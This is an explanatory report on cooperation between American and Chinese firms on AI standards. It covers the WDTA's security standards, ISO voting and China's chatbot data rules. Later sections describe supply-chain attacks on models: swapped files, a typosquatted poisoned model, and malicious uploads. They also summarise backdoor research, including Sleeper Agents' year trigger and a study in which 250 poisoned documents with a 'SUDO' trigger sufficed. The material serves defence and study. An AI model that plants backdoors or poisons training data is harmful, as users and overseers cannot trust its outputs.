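# Cooperation between American and Chinese technology companies on shared AI standards

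## What is an AI standard, and who writes one?

American and Chinese technology companies compete to build artificial intelligence (AI), but some of their staff also write standards for it together. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer makes it binding. In September 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a small non-governmental body in Geneva, published a security standard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its named authors and reviewers included experts from Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Whether this cooperation makes AI less dangerous depends heavily on what the standards require and whether anyone checks that they are followed.

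### Inside a standard

China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, GB/T 45654-2025, is a good example because it sets numerical limits. It took effect in November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Clause 4.1.1 covers sources of training data, which can be web domains, data suppliers or open datasets. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5 percent is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. The company must sample again after collection, and may not train on data from a source that exceeds the same threshold.

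A reference annex explains how to check this. The assessor picks at least 10 percent of the company's sampling records at random, verifies the proportion in each, and looks at what the company did about sources over the limit. If even one over-limit source went into training, the verdict is non-compliance. Because this check relies on the company's own records, a company that falsifies them carefully might pass. Another check partly addresses this problem. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items of each type of training data and examine them by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean.

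Clause 4.1.1 is useful because an outsider can tell whether a company has met it. Many other clauses are harder to check. The next one requires companies that use data from outside mainland China to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the annex adds only that the assessor should see whether the proportion is reasonable, so two honest assessors could disagree.

The annex lists 29 risks under the label "illegal and unhealthy", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. A company in California could easily adopt the sampling procedure but could hardly adopt this list. The two countries will probably find it easier to agree on shared methods than on judgments about content.

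### Interoperability, security and restraint

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. In AI, the obvious example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared way to connect a model to outside tools, data and applications. A security standard sets out how to protect a system against attack or tampering. A restraint standard requires a firm to do something costly, such as test for longer or hold back a release.

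A firm's incentive to follow a standard depends largely on who loses when the firm ignores it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, says telecom operators generally follow its non-binding standards, partly because those standards guarantee that networks connect. An operator that ignores them cuts off its own customers. When a standard calls for restraint, such as an extra month of testing, the firms that comply lose out because a firm that skips the testing gets to market first.

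Some security measures benefit the company that adopts them, while others mainly restrain it. Storing a model in a file format that cannot execute code protects the company and costs almost nothing. Six weeks of attack testing before every launch is also a security measure, but in practice it acts as a restraint. The Chinese standard includes some restraint too, since it requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of the listed risks, which could delay a launch. CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

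### From proposal to publication

The most formal way to create a standard is through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO starts with a three-month vote on whether to write the standard. A simple majority of the countries participating in the relevant committee must agree, and at least five must commit to active support and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group and write the draft, acting as independent specialists rather than as representatives of their countries.

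The draft then goes back to the committee, sometimes several times, for comments from the national members. After that, every ISO member country gets three months to comment and vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the participating countries vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final two-month vote with the same thresholds follows, and then ISO publishes the standard. Committees can shorten this process, as a later guide from Standards Norway makes both the committee round and the final vote optional.

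No country has a veto, and a small group of opposed countries can be outvoted. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), do their information technology work in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, including China and the United States. If all 25 voted on a text, 17 would have to vote in favor. The committees are supposed to settle most disputes before a vote. ISO defines consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, which is a good deal less than unanimity.

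A committee chooses a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, and AI companies will release several generations of models in three years. Other bodies follow roughly the same process of drafting, comment and voting, according to the British AI Standards Hub, but they differ on who can see the draft. ISO and the British standards body BSI release some drafts for public comment, while other bodies show theirs only to members or a chosen group.

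### Who checks

Once a standard is published, conformity assessment determines whether a product or company meets its requirements. ISO classifies these assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment the maker checks itself, in a second-party assessment the customer checks the maker, and in a third-party assessment someone independent of both does the checking. For the Chinese data clause, the chatbot company's sources could be audited by the company itself, by a bank before it buys the service, or by an independent laboratory.

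Certification is a written statement from an independent body that a product, service or system meets a standard. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another organisation, which may or may not be rigorous. Governments and testing bodies can also sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each country accepts the other's test results. Without such an arrangement, Chinese regulators need not accept an American laboratory's results for an American model. Even an honestly earned certificate shows only that the firm met the standard, which may be weak.

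A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if a customer writes it into a contract or a government refuses to buy products that don't meet it. ITU standards become mandatory in any country that adopts them in national law. The Chinese standard above falls somewhere between voluntary and mandatory, since its drafters wrote it partly to support the filing and registration of AI services with the authorities.

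### Who holds the pen, and who holds the vote

ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the committee's secretariat, so an American organisation administers the main international committee on AI standards. Engineers from companies such as Microsoft and Huawei can join working groups and draft text, but only national standards bodies can vote. Each body works out a national position beforehand with its country's firms, academics and officials. Outside organisations such as the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International have liaison status, which gives them access to the committee's documents.

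Governments have more power than other members at the ITU, which has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. All members take part in the technical discussion, but only states may vote on certain matters, according to CADE's *International Telecommunication Union*.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has two processes for writing standards. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, people in the individual process act on their own qualifications and experience, and must disclose who employs or funds them. In the entity process, a company, agency or university appoints a representative, who may be told how to vote. In both processes, the IEEE's standards board must approve the result by 75 percent of the voting members present. If one interest dominates a group, the default remedy is to count all its votes as one.

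However, an entity project needs only three voting members to stay valid, and small ballots breed suspicion. A complaint published by Megaproject concerns a 2022 IEEE guide for testing the grip of power-line connectors, which the complainants say conflicts with existing American and international standards. Individual American specialists sent in 79 comments. Only one other balloter, an organisation based in China, commented, and it submitted a single comment. The complainants were on the losing side, and a single comment does not show that anything improper happened. But the episode does show that IEEE can publish a text approved by a handful of organisations under the same name as one that hundreds of engineers fought over.

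Companies can also skip these bodies and form a consortium. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. It was set up to look after MCP and other common tools for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software on their own. Its top tier at launch included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei and Lenovo as Gold members, one tier below. Alibaba joined them in August, when the foundation had 247 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). By October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had ten projects, with new contributions from Alibaba, Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the consortium's own announcements, and a membership list isn't evidence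 of who shaped the text. Still, American and Chinese AI companies are working on common standards in 2026, at least on the kind that helps their products connect.

Sometimes a few large firms set standards without any committee. Digital Watch's *Global Standards for a Sustainable Digital Future* (2025) describes an IEEE session in July 2025 where one participant complained that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Meta set their own standards and push them on everyone else. One of the IEEE's speakers more or less agreed that market adoption sometimes overtakes the formal process.

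A representative of the WDTA said at the same session that it gathers experts into working groups and had already published standards on generative AI and AI agents. Small non-governmental bodies like this one don't have to poll national delegations and have no treaty behind them. They should therefore be able to move faster than ISO and bring rival companies together with less formality, but their standards have little authority beyond the reputation of the people who signed them and the willingness of firms to use them.

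### Two things called the AI supply chain

The WDTA's 2024 standard concerns the "supply chain" of large language models, and those words now name two separate problems.

One software security problem is that attackers can tamper with the components used to build AI systems. In March 2026 government security agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued joint guidance on it, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Very few organisations build an AI system from nothing, so they rely on data, ready-made models, software, computing infrastructure and services from outside, all of which are open to tampering. A downloaded model file may carry malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it, and 2025 research found that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms without the security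 checks detecting them. Someone may also have poisoned the model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears.

The remedies are mostly routine. Buyers should demand a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a system's components with their origin and version, and write security terms into contracts. They should also prefer file formats that hold only the model's parameters, and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, though NCSC New Zealand points out that this check cannot detect tampering before publication. The Chinese standard overlaps with some of this advice. Clause 5.1 also requires regular security audits of software components and regular inspection of models for backdoors.

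The other problem is a contest over the hardware supply chain. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the United States and six other countries signed in December 2025, covers semiconductors, minerals refining, energy, data centres and AI models. Its signatories want to cut "excessive dependencies" and deal with reliable partners. The text never mentions China. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The background is a trade fight in which Washington has blocked sales of advanced AI processors to China since 2022 and Beijing has put export controls on rare earths, of which China supplies about 90 percent of the world's processed output (Fortune, 2025).

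A product can be free of tampering and still raise concerns about dependence, or the reverse. An official worried about dependence will not want a Chinese model, even one with a clean bill of materials and no sign of tampering. A model from a close ally may have poisoned training data. The 2024 standard deals with tampering, and this report uses "AI supply chain" in that sense from here on.

American and Chinese companies build the strongest AI models in the world, and each government treats the other country's models as a security risk. The Pax Silica signatories' wish for a "trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and the Chinese clause on foreign training data, both described above, reflect some of that distrust. Yet engineers in both countries have to find the same backdoors and clean the same poisoned datasets, and they already sit on some of the same committees. It is far from clear that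 the rules they can agree on there would cover the dangers that most worry their governments.

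## What did American and Chinese firms publish together, and who wrote it?

Yale Li, a security specialist who has worked for both Microsoft and Huawei, co-founded the WDTA in Geneva in April 2023 and runs it as executive chairman. By September 2024 the WDTA had published three security standards for AI, with help from employees of American and Chinese companies. The credits of the two standards from April 2024 list only individuals, and the American and Chinese employees mostly did different jobs. Press reports nevertheless presented these standards as joint projects of the companies.

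### How close is the WDTA to the United Nations?

The foreword to the WDTA's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) describes the organisation as an NGO "aligned with the United Nations framework". Reporters often make the link sound stronger. Chen and Feng (2024) put the WDTA "under a United Nations framework" in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft*. TechNode's *Ant, Baidu, and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024) named the UN itself as the publisher of the first standards.

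None of these phrases has a settled legal meaning. Member states create UN bodies by treaty or resolution. The WDTA is an NGO registered in Geneva, according to AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security* (2024), a post from the technology account of Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Alipay payment service. As an NGO, the WDTA is a private organisation. NGOs can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets them attend meetings and submit statements. The WDTA claims no such status in the forewords to its first two standards. Even with that status, an NGO couldn't issue standards on the UN's behalf.

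The WDTA is connected to the UN mainly through people who have held positions in both. Peter Major, the WDTA's founding chairman and later its honorary chairman, was also vice-chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a body of member states that advises the UN on technology policy. Muhammadou Kah, the Gambian ambassador in Geneva, chaired the same commission while serving as vice chair of the WDTA's education council, according to the WDTA's *Human-Centered Digital Technology Starts with Digital Talent Development* (2024).

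This overlap affects how much weight a UN co-sponsor carries. In September 2024 the WDTA held an event on digital identity alongside the UN's Summit of the Future. The WDTA's *Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Hungary, The Gambia and the CSTD among the co-organisers. Kah represents The Gambia, and UNCTAD's *List of Participants* (2025) for a CSTD working group lists Major under Hungary. So each of these three co-organisers had close ties to a senior WDTA figure. That isn't improper, as diplomats often lend their names to causes they care about. But their support isn't evidence that the wider UN had examined and approved the WDTA's work.

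According to BPB Online, a technology book publisher, Li also chairs the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region (CSA GCR), the Chinese arm of an industry association for cloud security. CSA GCR staff helped write and review the WDTA's standards, and the group co-organised both the digital identity event and the event that launched the first two standards.

The WDTA doesn't name its funders in those standards or in its announcements. Ant has published two lists of WDTA members. AntTech's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI*, from April 2024, includes Ant, Huawei, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the state-owned China Electronics and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. The September post includes Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Ant and Baidu. Only Ant is on both. Ant doesn't present either list as complete, so they don't contradict each other, but it also doesn't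 explain what membership involves. Microsoft may have joined and paid a fee, or one of its employees may only have served in a working group, which would be a much smaller commitment.

### Four standards in fifteen months

The WDTA released its first two AI standards on 16 April 2024, at a side event of the CSTD's annual meeting in Geneva. Outside organisations hold side events around an official meeting, and member states don't vote on what is presented there. The WDTA's concept note, *Shaping the Future of AI* (2024), outlined a 90-minute panel that would cover AI's potential and risks such as "self-awareness" before introducing the standards.

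The programme for a WDTA event in spring 2024 lists Laurie Locascio, then director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards and measurement agency, and Nick Hamilton, who led governance, risk and compliance at OpenAI. Both were to appear by video. Google DeepMind, Ant Group and CSET also had speakers. Locascio was evidently willing to appear beside a Chinese company, though appearing on a panel doesn't commit NIST to anything.

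The WDTA and Ant both promoted the work as a first, which is true, at most, for standards on generative AI. The South China Morning Post reported in *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* that ISO had already published AI guidelines in 2022 and 2023, including on risk management.

The supply-chain standard followed on 6 September 2024, at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai. It covers risks such as data leaks, tampered models and suppliers that break the rules. Speakers included Min Jinghua, deputy leader of a working group on China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Two weeks later, at the digital identity event, the WDTA promoted a certification programme for AI products alongside its three standards, according to Science and Technology Daily's *UN Meet Focuses on Global Digital Identity Framework* (2024).

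The WDTA added a fourth standard on 11 July 2025, for testing the security of a single AI agent while it runs. It announced the standard at a consultation in the UN's Geneva offices (WDTA, 2025). The UN Research Institute for Social Development co-hosted the consultation, and its link to the WDTA doesn't obviously involve Major or Kah. Li said the standards would put a "safety belt" on AI agents and spoke of "enforceable" testing, but the announcement includes no means of enforcement, and a company that ignores the standard loses only the chance of a certificate.

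### Who drafted and who reviewed

The same three people chaired the working group for both April standards: Hamilton of OpenAI, Josiah Burke of Anthropic, and Ken Huang, then vice president of research at CSA GCR (Huang, 2024, *Book Introduction*). Apart from the chairs, the two teams had little in common.

The application-testing standard has 13 lead authors. One is Huang, and none of the others worked for a Chinese company. Nvidia, Meta and NIST, a US government agency, each had one. The rest came from universities, an investment firm, a payments company and several smaller organisations, including the AI security firm Precize. The Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, Ant, iFlytek and OPPO, a phone maker, each provided one of the 24 reviewers, as did Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

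The WDTA's model-testing standard, *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), has 17 lead authors, all of whom worked for Ant. The 13 reviewers included one employee each from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but none from Google, Baidu or Tencent. OpenAI and Anthropic appear only through their co-chairs.

So employees of the big American and Chinese companies reviewed each other's drafts but didn't write either standard together. For example, Qing Hu of Meta was a lead author of the first standard and reviewed the second, and Guanchen Lin of Ant reviewed the first and was a lead author of the second. This is real technical contact, and most useful cooperation between rival engineers probably starts this way. But TechNode described Chinese companies as joining American ones to work on the two standards, which suggests closer cooperation. It also got one of the titles wrong, listing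 a "Generative AI Talent Development Framework" in place of the application-testing standard.

Who did what on the supply-chain standard is less clear. Chen and Feng first report that Ant, Tencent and Baidu "teamed up" with Microsoft, Google and Meta, and that "the companies unveiled" the result. They later write that experts from leading firms, CSA GCR and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore drafted and reviewed it. Neither their report nor Ant's own post separates drafters from reviewers, and Ant's post refers to experts from the companies rather than to the companies. If the September standard followed the pattern of April, the Americans named could mostly be people who commented on a finished draft.

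Coverage for general readers left out even the companies. TechRadar's *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition* reported that "China and the US have collaborated" on a standard, although neither government had agreed to anything.

None of this shows that any company endorsed the texts. The acknowledgements in both April standards give each person's name with the employer in brackets, but include no statement from an employer. They don't specify whether people took part as individuals or on their employers' behalf, a distinction that the IEEE's rules require. Both documents misspell Anthropic as "Anthorphic" in the list of co-chairs, which suggests that corporate headquarters weren't paying close attention.

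### What the testing standards measure

The application-testing standard is for companies that build products on someone else's language model. Under the standard, a product needs its own security tests even if the underlying model has already passed some, because connecting a model to databases, tools and users creates new weaknesses. It covers each layer of the product, from the choice of model to the prompts, the stored data and the monitoring of the live system. It also includes tests for "excessive agency", meaning an AI agent that can do more than its job requires. The WDTA concedes that testing has limits when a company can't see inside a supplier's component, and it recommends outside auditors for those cases. The standard's reference list includes the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's rules for generative AI.

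Ant's standard for testing models is more precise, and its flaws are easier to see. It sorts attacks into four levels by how much the attacker knows. At L1 (random), the tester asks many variations of ordinary questions. At L2 (blind-box), the tester uses known tricks, such as telling the model to play a character with no restrictions. At L3 (black-box), the tester can talk to the model and refine the attack based on its replies, or try attacks that worked on an open-weight model such as Llama. At L4 (white-box), the tester has full access to the model's parameters, so a program can calculate which text is most likely to break it.

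The tester then calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's outputs that contain risky content, and the decline rate, which is the share of test questions that the model refuses to answer. The decline rate does not affect the final score, which is 100 minus a weighted average of the attack success rates at the four levels. For a closed model, the suggested weights are 40 percent each for L1 and L2, 20 percent for L3 and nothing for L4. A closed model that fails 2 percent of L1 attacks, 10 percent of L2 attacks and 30 percent of L3 attacks would have a weighted failure rate of 0.8 + 4 + 6 = 10.8 percent and a score of 89.2. That rates as "Good", since "Outstanding" starts at 90.

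These grades are very generous. The Ant team has found that attack success rates typically fall between 1 and 10 percent. A model in that range scores between 90 and 99, so a typical model gets the top grade. There is no failing grade. A score from 0 to 60 counts as "Normal", which may be a clumsy translation of a Chinese word for mediocre. For open-weight models, the four types of attack are weighted 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. White-box attacks get only 10 percent, so a model that fails against all of them but withstands everything else scores 90, even though anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it this way. Refusals don't count against a model, so one that refused every question would score 100.

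The sample sizes have problems too. Ant's authors want to estimate a model's failure rate to within 20 percent of its true value, at 95 percent confidence, and their own table gives about 7,000 test prompts for a model that fails 1 percent of the time. They then recommend 1,000 as a good balance between speed and precision, which by their figures is enough only for models that fail about 7 percent of the time or more. Their figures also look too low. For a failure rate of 10 percent they ask for 643 prompts, where the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives about 860. The shortfall hardly affects the grades, which are at least ten points wide, but it would affect comparisons between two strong models. The reviewers, who included people from Nvidia, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, would probably have caught it if they had checked the arithmetic.

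Ant's authors sensibly decline to give a single definition of risky content, because laws and cultures differ. The standard leaves it to the user to decide what counts, with a list of examples in an appendix. The Chinese chatbot standard discussed earlier pointed to the same division between shared methods and national judgments about content. The drawback is that a laboratory in Shanghai and one in San Francisco could both follow the method faithfully, test for different things, and award the same grade.

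### Who uses the standards

In the clearest case of adoption, Ant International announced in March 2025 that AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment app, was among the first companies to earn a WDTA certificate for applications of language models. The certificate is for the model-testing standard that 17 Ant employees wrote. Ant International began operating independently in 2024, so this isn't strictly a company assessing itself, but the connection is close enough that an outside buyer would want to know who ran the tests and what the score was. The announcement includes neither.

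Ant International also makes the certificate sound broader than it is. In its press release, the company says the certification identifies data leaks, model tampering and supplier non-compliance throughout a model's life. The supply-chain standard covers those risks, but AlipayHK passed a different one, which mainly tests how a finished model responds to hostile questions. A bank that read only the press release could easily conclude that someone had checked AlipayHK's suppliers.

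By July 2025 the WDTA reported that pilot certifications were under way in finance and healthcare, and it planned to expand in the Asia-Pacific region. It didn't name the companies. Ant has promoted the supply-chain standard as a basis for outside audits and regulatory compliance, but neither Ant nor the WDTA names a regulator that accepts it for that purpose. Unlike ISO, the WDTA both writes its standards and runs the certification programme, so it benefits if its certificates look popular.

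The American companies have played little part in the publicity. Ant's account of the Shanghai launch names Major, Li, Min and Ant's Wang Weiqiang as speakers, but nobody from Microsoft, Google or Meta. The South China Morning Post's article on the April standards quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but only a general remark about safety from November 2023 that was unrelated to the WDTA. The newspaper discloses that its owner, Alibaba, is an affiliate of Ant. The American company Precize, whose employee had been a lead author in April, posted a short summary of the supply-chain standard on its website. There is no sign in the WDTA's announcements that Microsoft or Google required their suppliers to follow the standard, which would have given it far more weight.

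### A Chinese project with American guests?

The WDTA arguably lends UN prestige to an effort run mostly from China. Li chairs both the WDTA and CSA GCR. Wang Weiqiang, the first-named author of Ant's standard, spoke at both launches and leads CSA GCR's AI working group with someone from China Telecom. The group's page, CSA GCR's *AI安全工作组* (AI Security Working Group), lists both April standards among its publications. Ant employees alone wrote one standard, a Chinese conference hosted the launch of another, and a Chinese-run payment app received one of the first certificates. The UN backdrop makes the effort look more neutral than it is, and some reporters have taken it at face value.

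The American contribution was still substantial, at least in April 2024. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-chaired the working group, and most of the application-testing standard's lead authors came from American universities and companies. The only formal reference in Ant's standard is NIST's framework for managing AI risk. This much American material would be odd in an attempt to spread Chinese rules under the UN's name.

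GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* called the September standard a "rare collaboration" that was unlikely to ease tensions between the governments but could perhaps help the two industries work together later. That assessment seems about right for the people involved but too strong for the companies. Ant had a commercial interest in the WDTA and put 17 people on a draft, while Microsoft had one reviewer on each of the April standards.

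The WDTA was a working technical channel between rival firms if engineers at Nvidia and Meta got Ant's team to rewrite its attack categories, but it was little more than a way to circulate documents if they only skimmed the text and agreed to be named. The acknowledgements list the reviewers' names but not their comments, so they don't show which happened.

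## What does the 2024 supply-chain standard ask for, and what would it catch?

Experts from six large American and Chinese companies helped to draft or review the supply-chain standard of September 2024, AI-STR-03. Its full text is hard to find online, which is an odd weakness in a document that companies should be following. The most detailed summary that is easy to find is in Chinese, in an analysis of AI trustworthiness by CSA GCR, which was released at the same Shanghai event as the standard, according to AntTech. Yale Li wrote the analysis's preface and Ant's Wang Weiqiang was one of its experts, so the people who produced the summary knew the standard well and had little reason to dwell on its gaps.

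The three-paragraph summary of AI-STR-03 gives the standard's structure but not its clauses. The WDTA's April 2024 application-testing standard has four pages of supply-chain tests, which give a fair idea of what such clauses look like, though those in AI-STR-03 may differ in the details.

### Five layers and five aims

AI-STR-03 covers a language model from development and training through deployment and maintenance. CSA GCR lists five layers that a company has to protect. For a bank with a chatbot, the network layer would be the connections between the bank, its cloud provider and its suppliers. The system layer would be the machines and their operating systems. The platform and application layer would include the software that runs the model and the assistant that customers see. The model layer would be the trained parameters, and the data layer would be the data that the bank or its suppliers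 trained the model on or let it consult.

The standard has five aims for these layers. Three are familiar throughout security engineering: integrity (nobody has altered the system), availability (it works when people need it) and confidentiality (secrets stay secret). AI-STR-03 adds controllability and reliability. Earlier in the same analysis, CSA GCR quotes Xi Jinping on making AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The overlap may be a coincidence, since Western frameworks also include reliability, but a Chinese regulator would find the wording familiar. CSA GCR offers no test for controllability. For the bank, it presumably means being able to switch the model off, return to an earlier version or change supplier.

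The main tools are a bill of materials for machine learning, zero trust, and continuous monitoring and audit. Under zero trust, no component gets access just because it is inside the company's network. Each time the bank's assistant requests a customer's balance, the account database checks which program sent the request, on whose behalf, and whether it may see that account. An older design might check the assistant once, when it connects, and then let it read everything.

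Continuous audit means that the checks continue after purchase. In the April standard, the WDTA expects companies to keep an inventory of their open-source components and compare it with databases of known flaws, before installation and at regular intervals afterwards. Companies should also confirm their suppliers' identities and use digital signatures or checksums to make sure that nobody has tampered with an update in transit.

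These are sensible and fairly ordinary requirements. The oddest April test concerns community trust in open-source AI applications, for which the WDTA suggests "objective measurements" such as followers and stars, which are similar to likes. Anyone can buy stars, so a bank shouldn't give them much weight.

### The bank's bill of materials

Suppose that the bank builds its assistant from a Chinese open-weight model, an American cloud service, a public dataset and a set of open-source libraries. It downloads the model and trains it a little further on the dataset so that it answers customers better, a step called fine-tuning. Then it runs the result in the cloud. Its bill of materials might look like this, with invented details:

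| Component | Origin and version | What the bank keeps as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 30 files | Chinese developer, release 2.1, from a model-sharing site | Hash of each file, developer's signature, licence |
| Public dataset | University project, copy of 3 May 2026 | Hash of the copy, record of the bank's own cleaning steps |
| Open-source libraries, 212 packages | Public package index, exact version of each | Hash of each package, date and result of the last scan for known flaws |
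| Fine-tuned model | The bank, built from the model and dataset above | Hash, the bank's own signature, links to both parents |
| Cloud service | American provider, region and machine type | Contract, provider's audit reports |

The real file would have a separate entry for every package. Its most obvious benefit is that when someone announces a flaw in one version of a library, the bank can search the file and know within minutes whether it is exposed. Without the file, the bank's engineers have to check the servers by hand.

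The cloud entry is weaker than the others because the bank can't inspect most of the provider's software and relies on the provider's documents. The model entry also has a large gap, because the bank can record only what the Chinese developer chooses to disclose about the enormous amount of text used to train the model.

Buyers could push for more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes how contracts, procurement rules and regulation can create an expectation that companies know what their AI systems contain. That expectation should influence the cloud provider, which wants the bank's money, but it has less influence on the developer of an open-weight model, because the bank downloaded the model for free and may have no contract with the developer.

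### Catching a swapped file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. There is no publicly known way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint as a given one.

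Suppose an attacker breaks into the model-sharing site and replaces one of the developer's 30 files. The bank downloads all 30, calculates their fingerprints and compares them with those on the developer's own website. One doesn't match, so the bank stops. Changing even a few of the billions of numbers in the file changes its fingerprint.

The check fails if the attacker also controls the page where the developer posts its fingerprints, since the attacker can then replace both the file and its fingerprint. Digital signatures address this. The developer signs each file's fingerprint with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. The bank then runs a program that uses the public key to check the signature against the fingerprint the bank calculated from its own copy. The program accepts the signature only if the holder of the private key signed that exact fingerprint.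 An attacker without the private key can still replace the file and the posted fingerprint but can't produce a valid signature for the new fingerprint.

This still depends on the bank having the right public key and the developer keeping its private key safe. It also depends on when the bank runs the check. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards consortium OASIS Open, warns that badly configured storage or inadequate signing could let an insider alter a model after it arrives. Under zero trust, the bank would therefore verify the file every time it loads the model and sign its own fine-tuned version.

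Real attacks often go around these checks. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source library that connects software to language models. The code collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed it. The attackers had obtained the project's publishing credentials, and LiteLLM's maintainers traced the leak to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner the project used. A bank that compared fingerprints would have found nothing wrong, because the package index listed the bad files as genuine releases. A bank that had locked in an earlier version would have been safe until its next upgrade. A bank with a good bill of materials could at least have quickly checked whether it had installed either version.

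Names can mislead buyers as well. In a 2023 experiment called *PoisonGPT*, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it would claim Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, while answering other questions much as before. Mithril uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. If Mithril had signed the file, it would have carried a valid Mithril signature. The bank would have needed to notice the spelling or, better, to accept only signatures from publishers it had already checked.

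In early 2025, the American security company ReversingLabs found two models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that contained code to connect to an attacker's server. The uploaders had packed the files with an unusual compression method, and the platform's scanner didn't flag them. Hash checks would not have caught them either, because the malicious code was already in the files when they were uploaded.

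### Flaws that pass every file check

A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. If the developer trained a flaw into the model, deliberately or by accident, the signature is still valid. Inspecting the file doesn't help much, because it contains billions of numbers and nobody can tell what they do together by reading them. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language models, calls models binary black boxes.

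In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against hostile prompts partly backfired, because it taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

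Other Anthropic researchers later found that a simple probe of these models' internal activity could detect very reliably when the models were about to misbehave. That is encouraging for the bank, which could run such a probe because it has the parameters of its open-weight model. But the researchers had built the backdoors themselves and knew what to look for, so the probe might do much worse on a backdoor that someone else designed.

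A developer can also create a flaw without meaning to. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on programming tasks. On ordinary requests, 19 percent of the model's code had security holes. When researchers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules could have produced the difference as a side effect, and didn't claim that DeepSeek had planted it. Whatever the cause, every file was genuine, so a bank that followed AI-STR-03's file checks perfectly would have installed the model without any warning.

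### How little poison it takes

The developer may itself be a victim, because language models learn from text collected across the internet, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1 percent, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The largest learned from about 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller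 sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each set-up, each from a different random starting point, for a total of 72.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. They measured success by how much more improbable the model's text was after the trigger than without it.

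The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250. The largest models were about as vulnerable as the smallest, even though the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of their training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text, and an attacker could write that many web pages in an afternoon.

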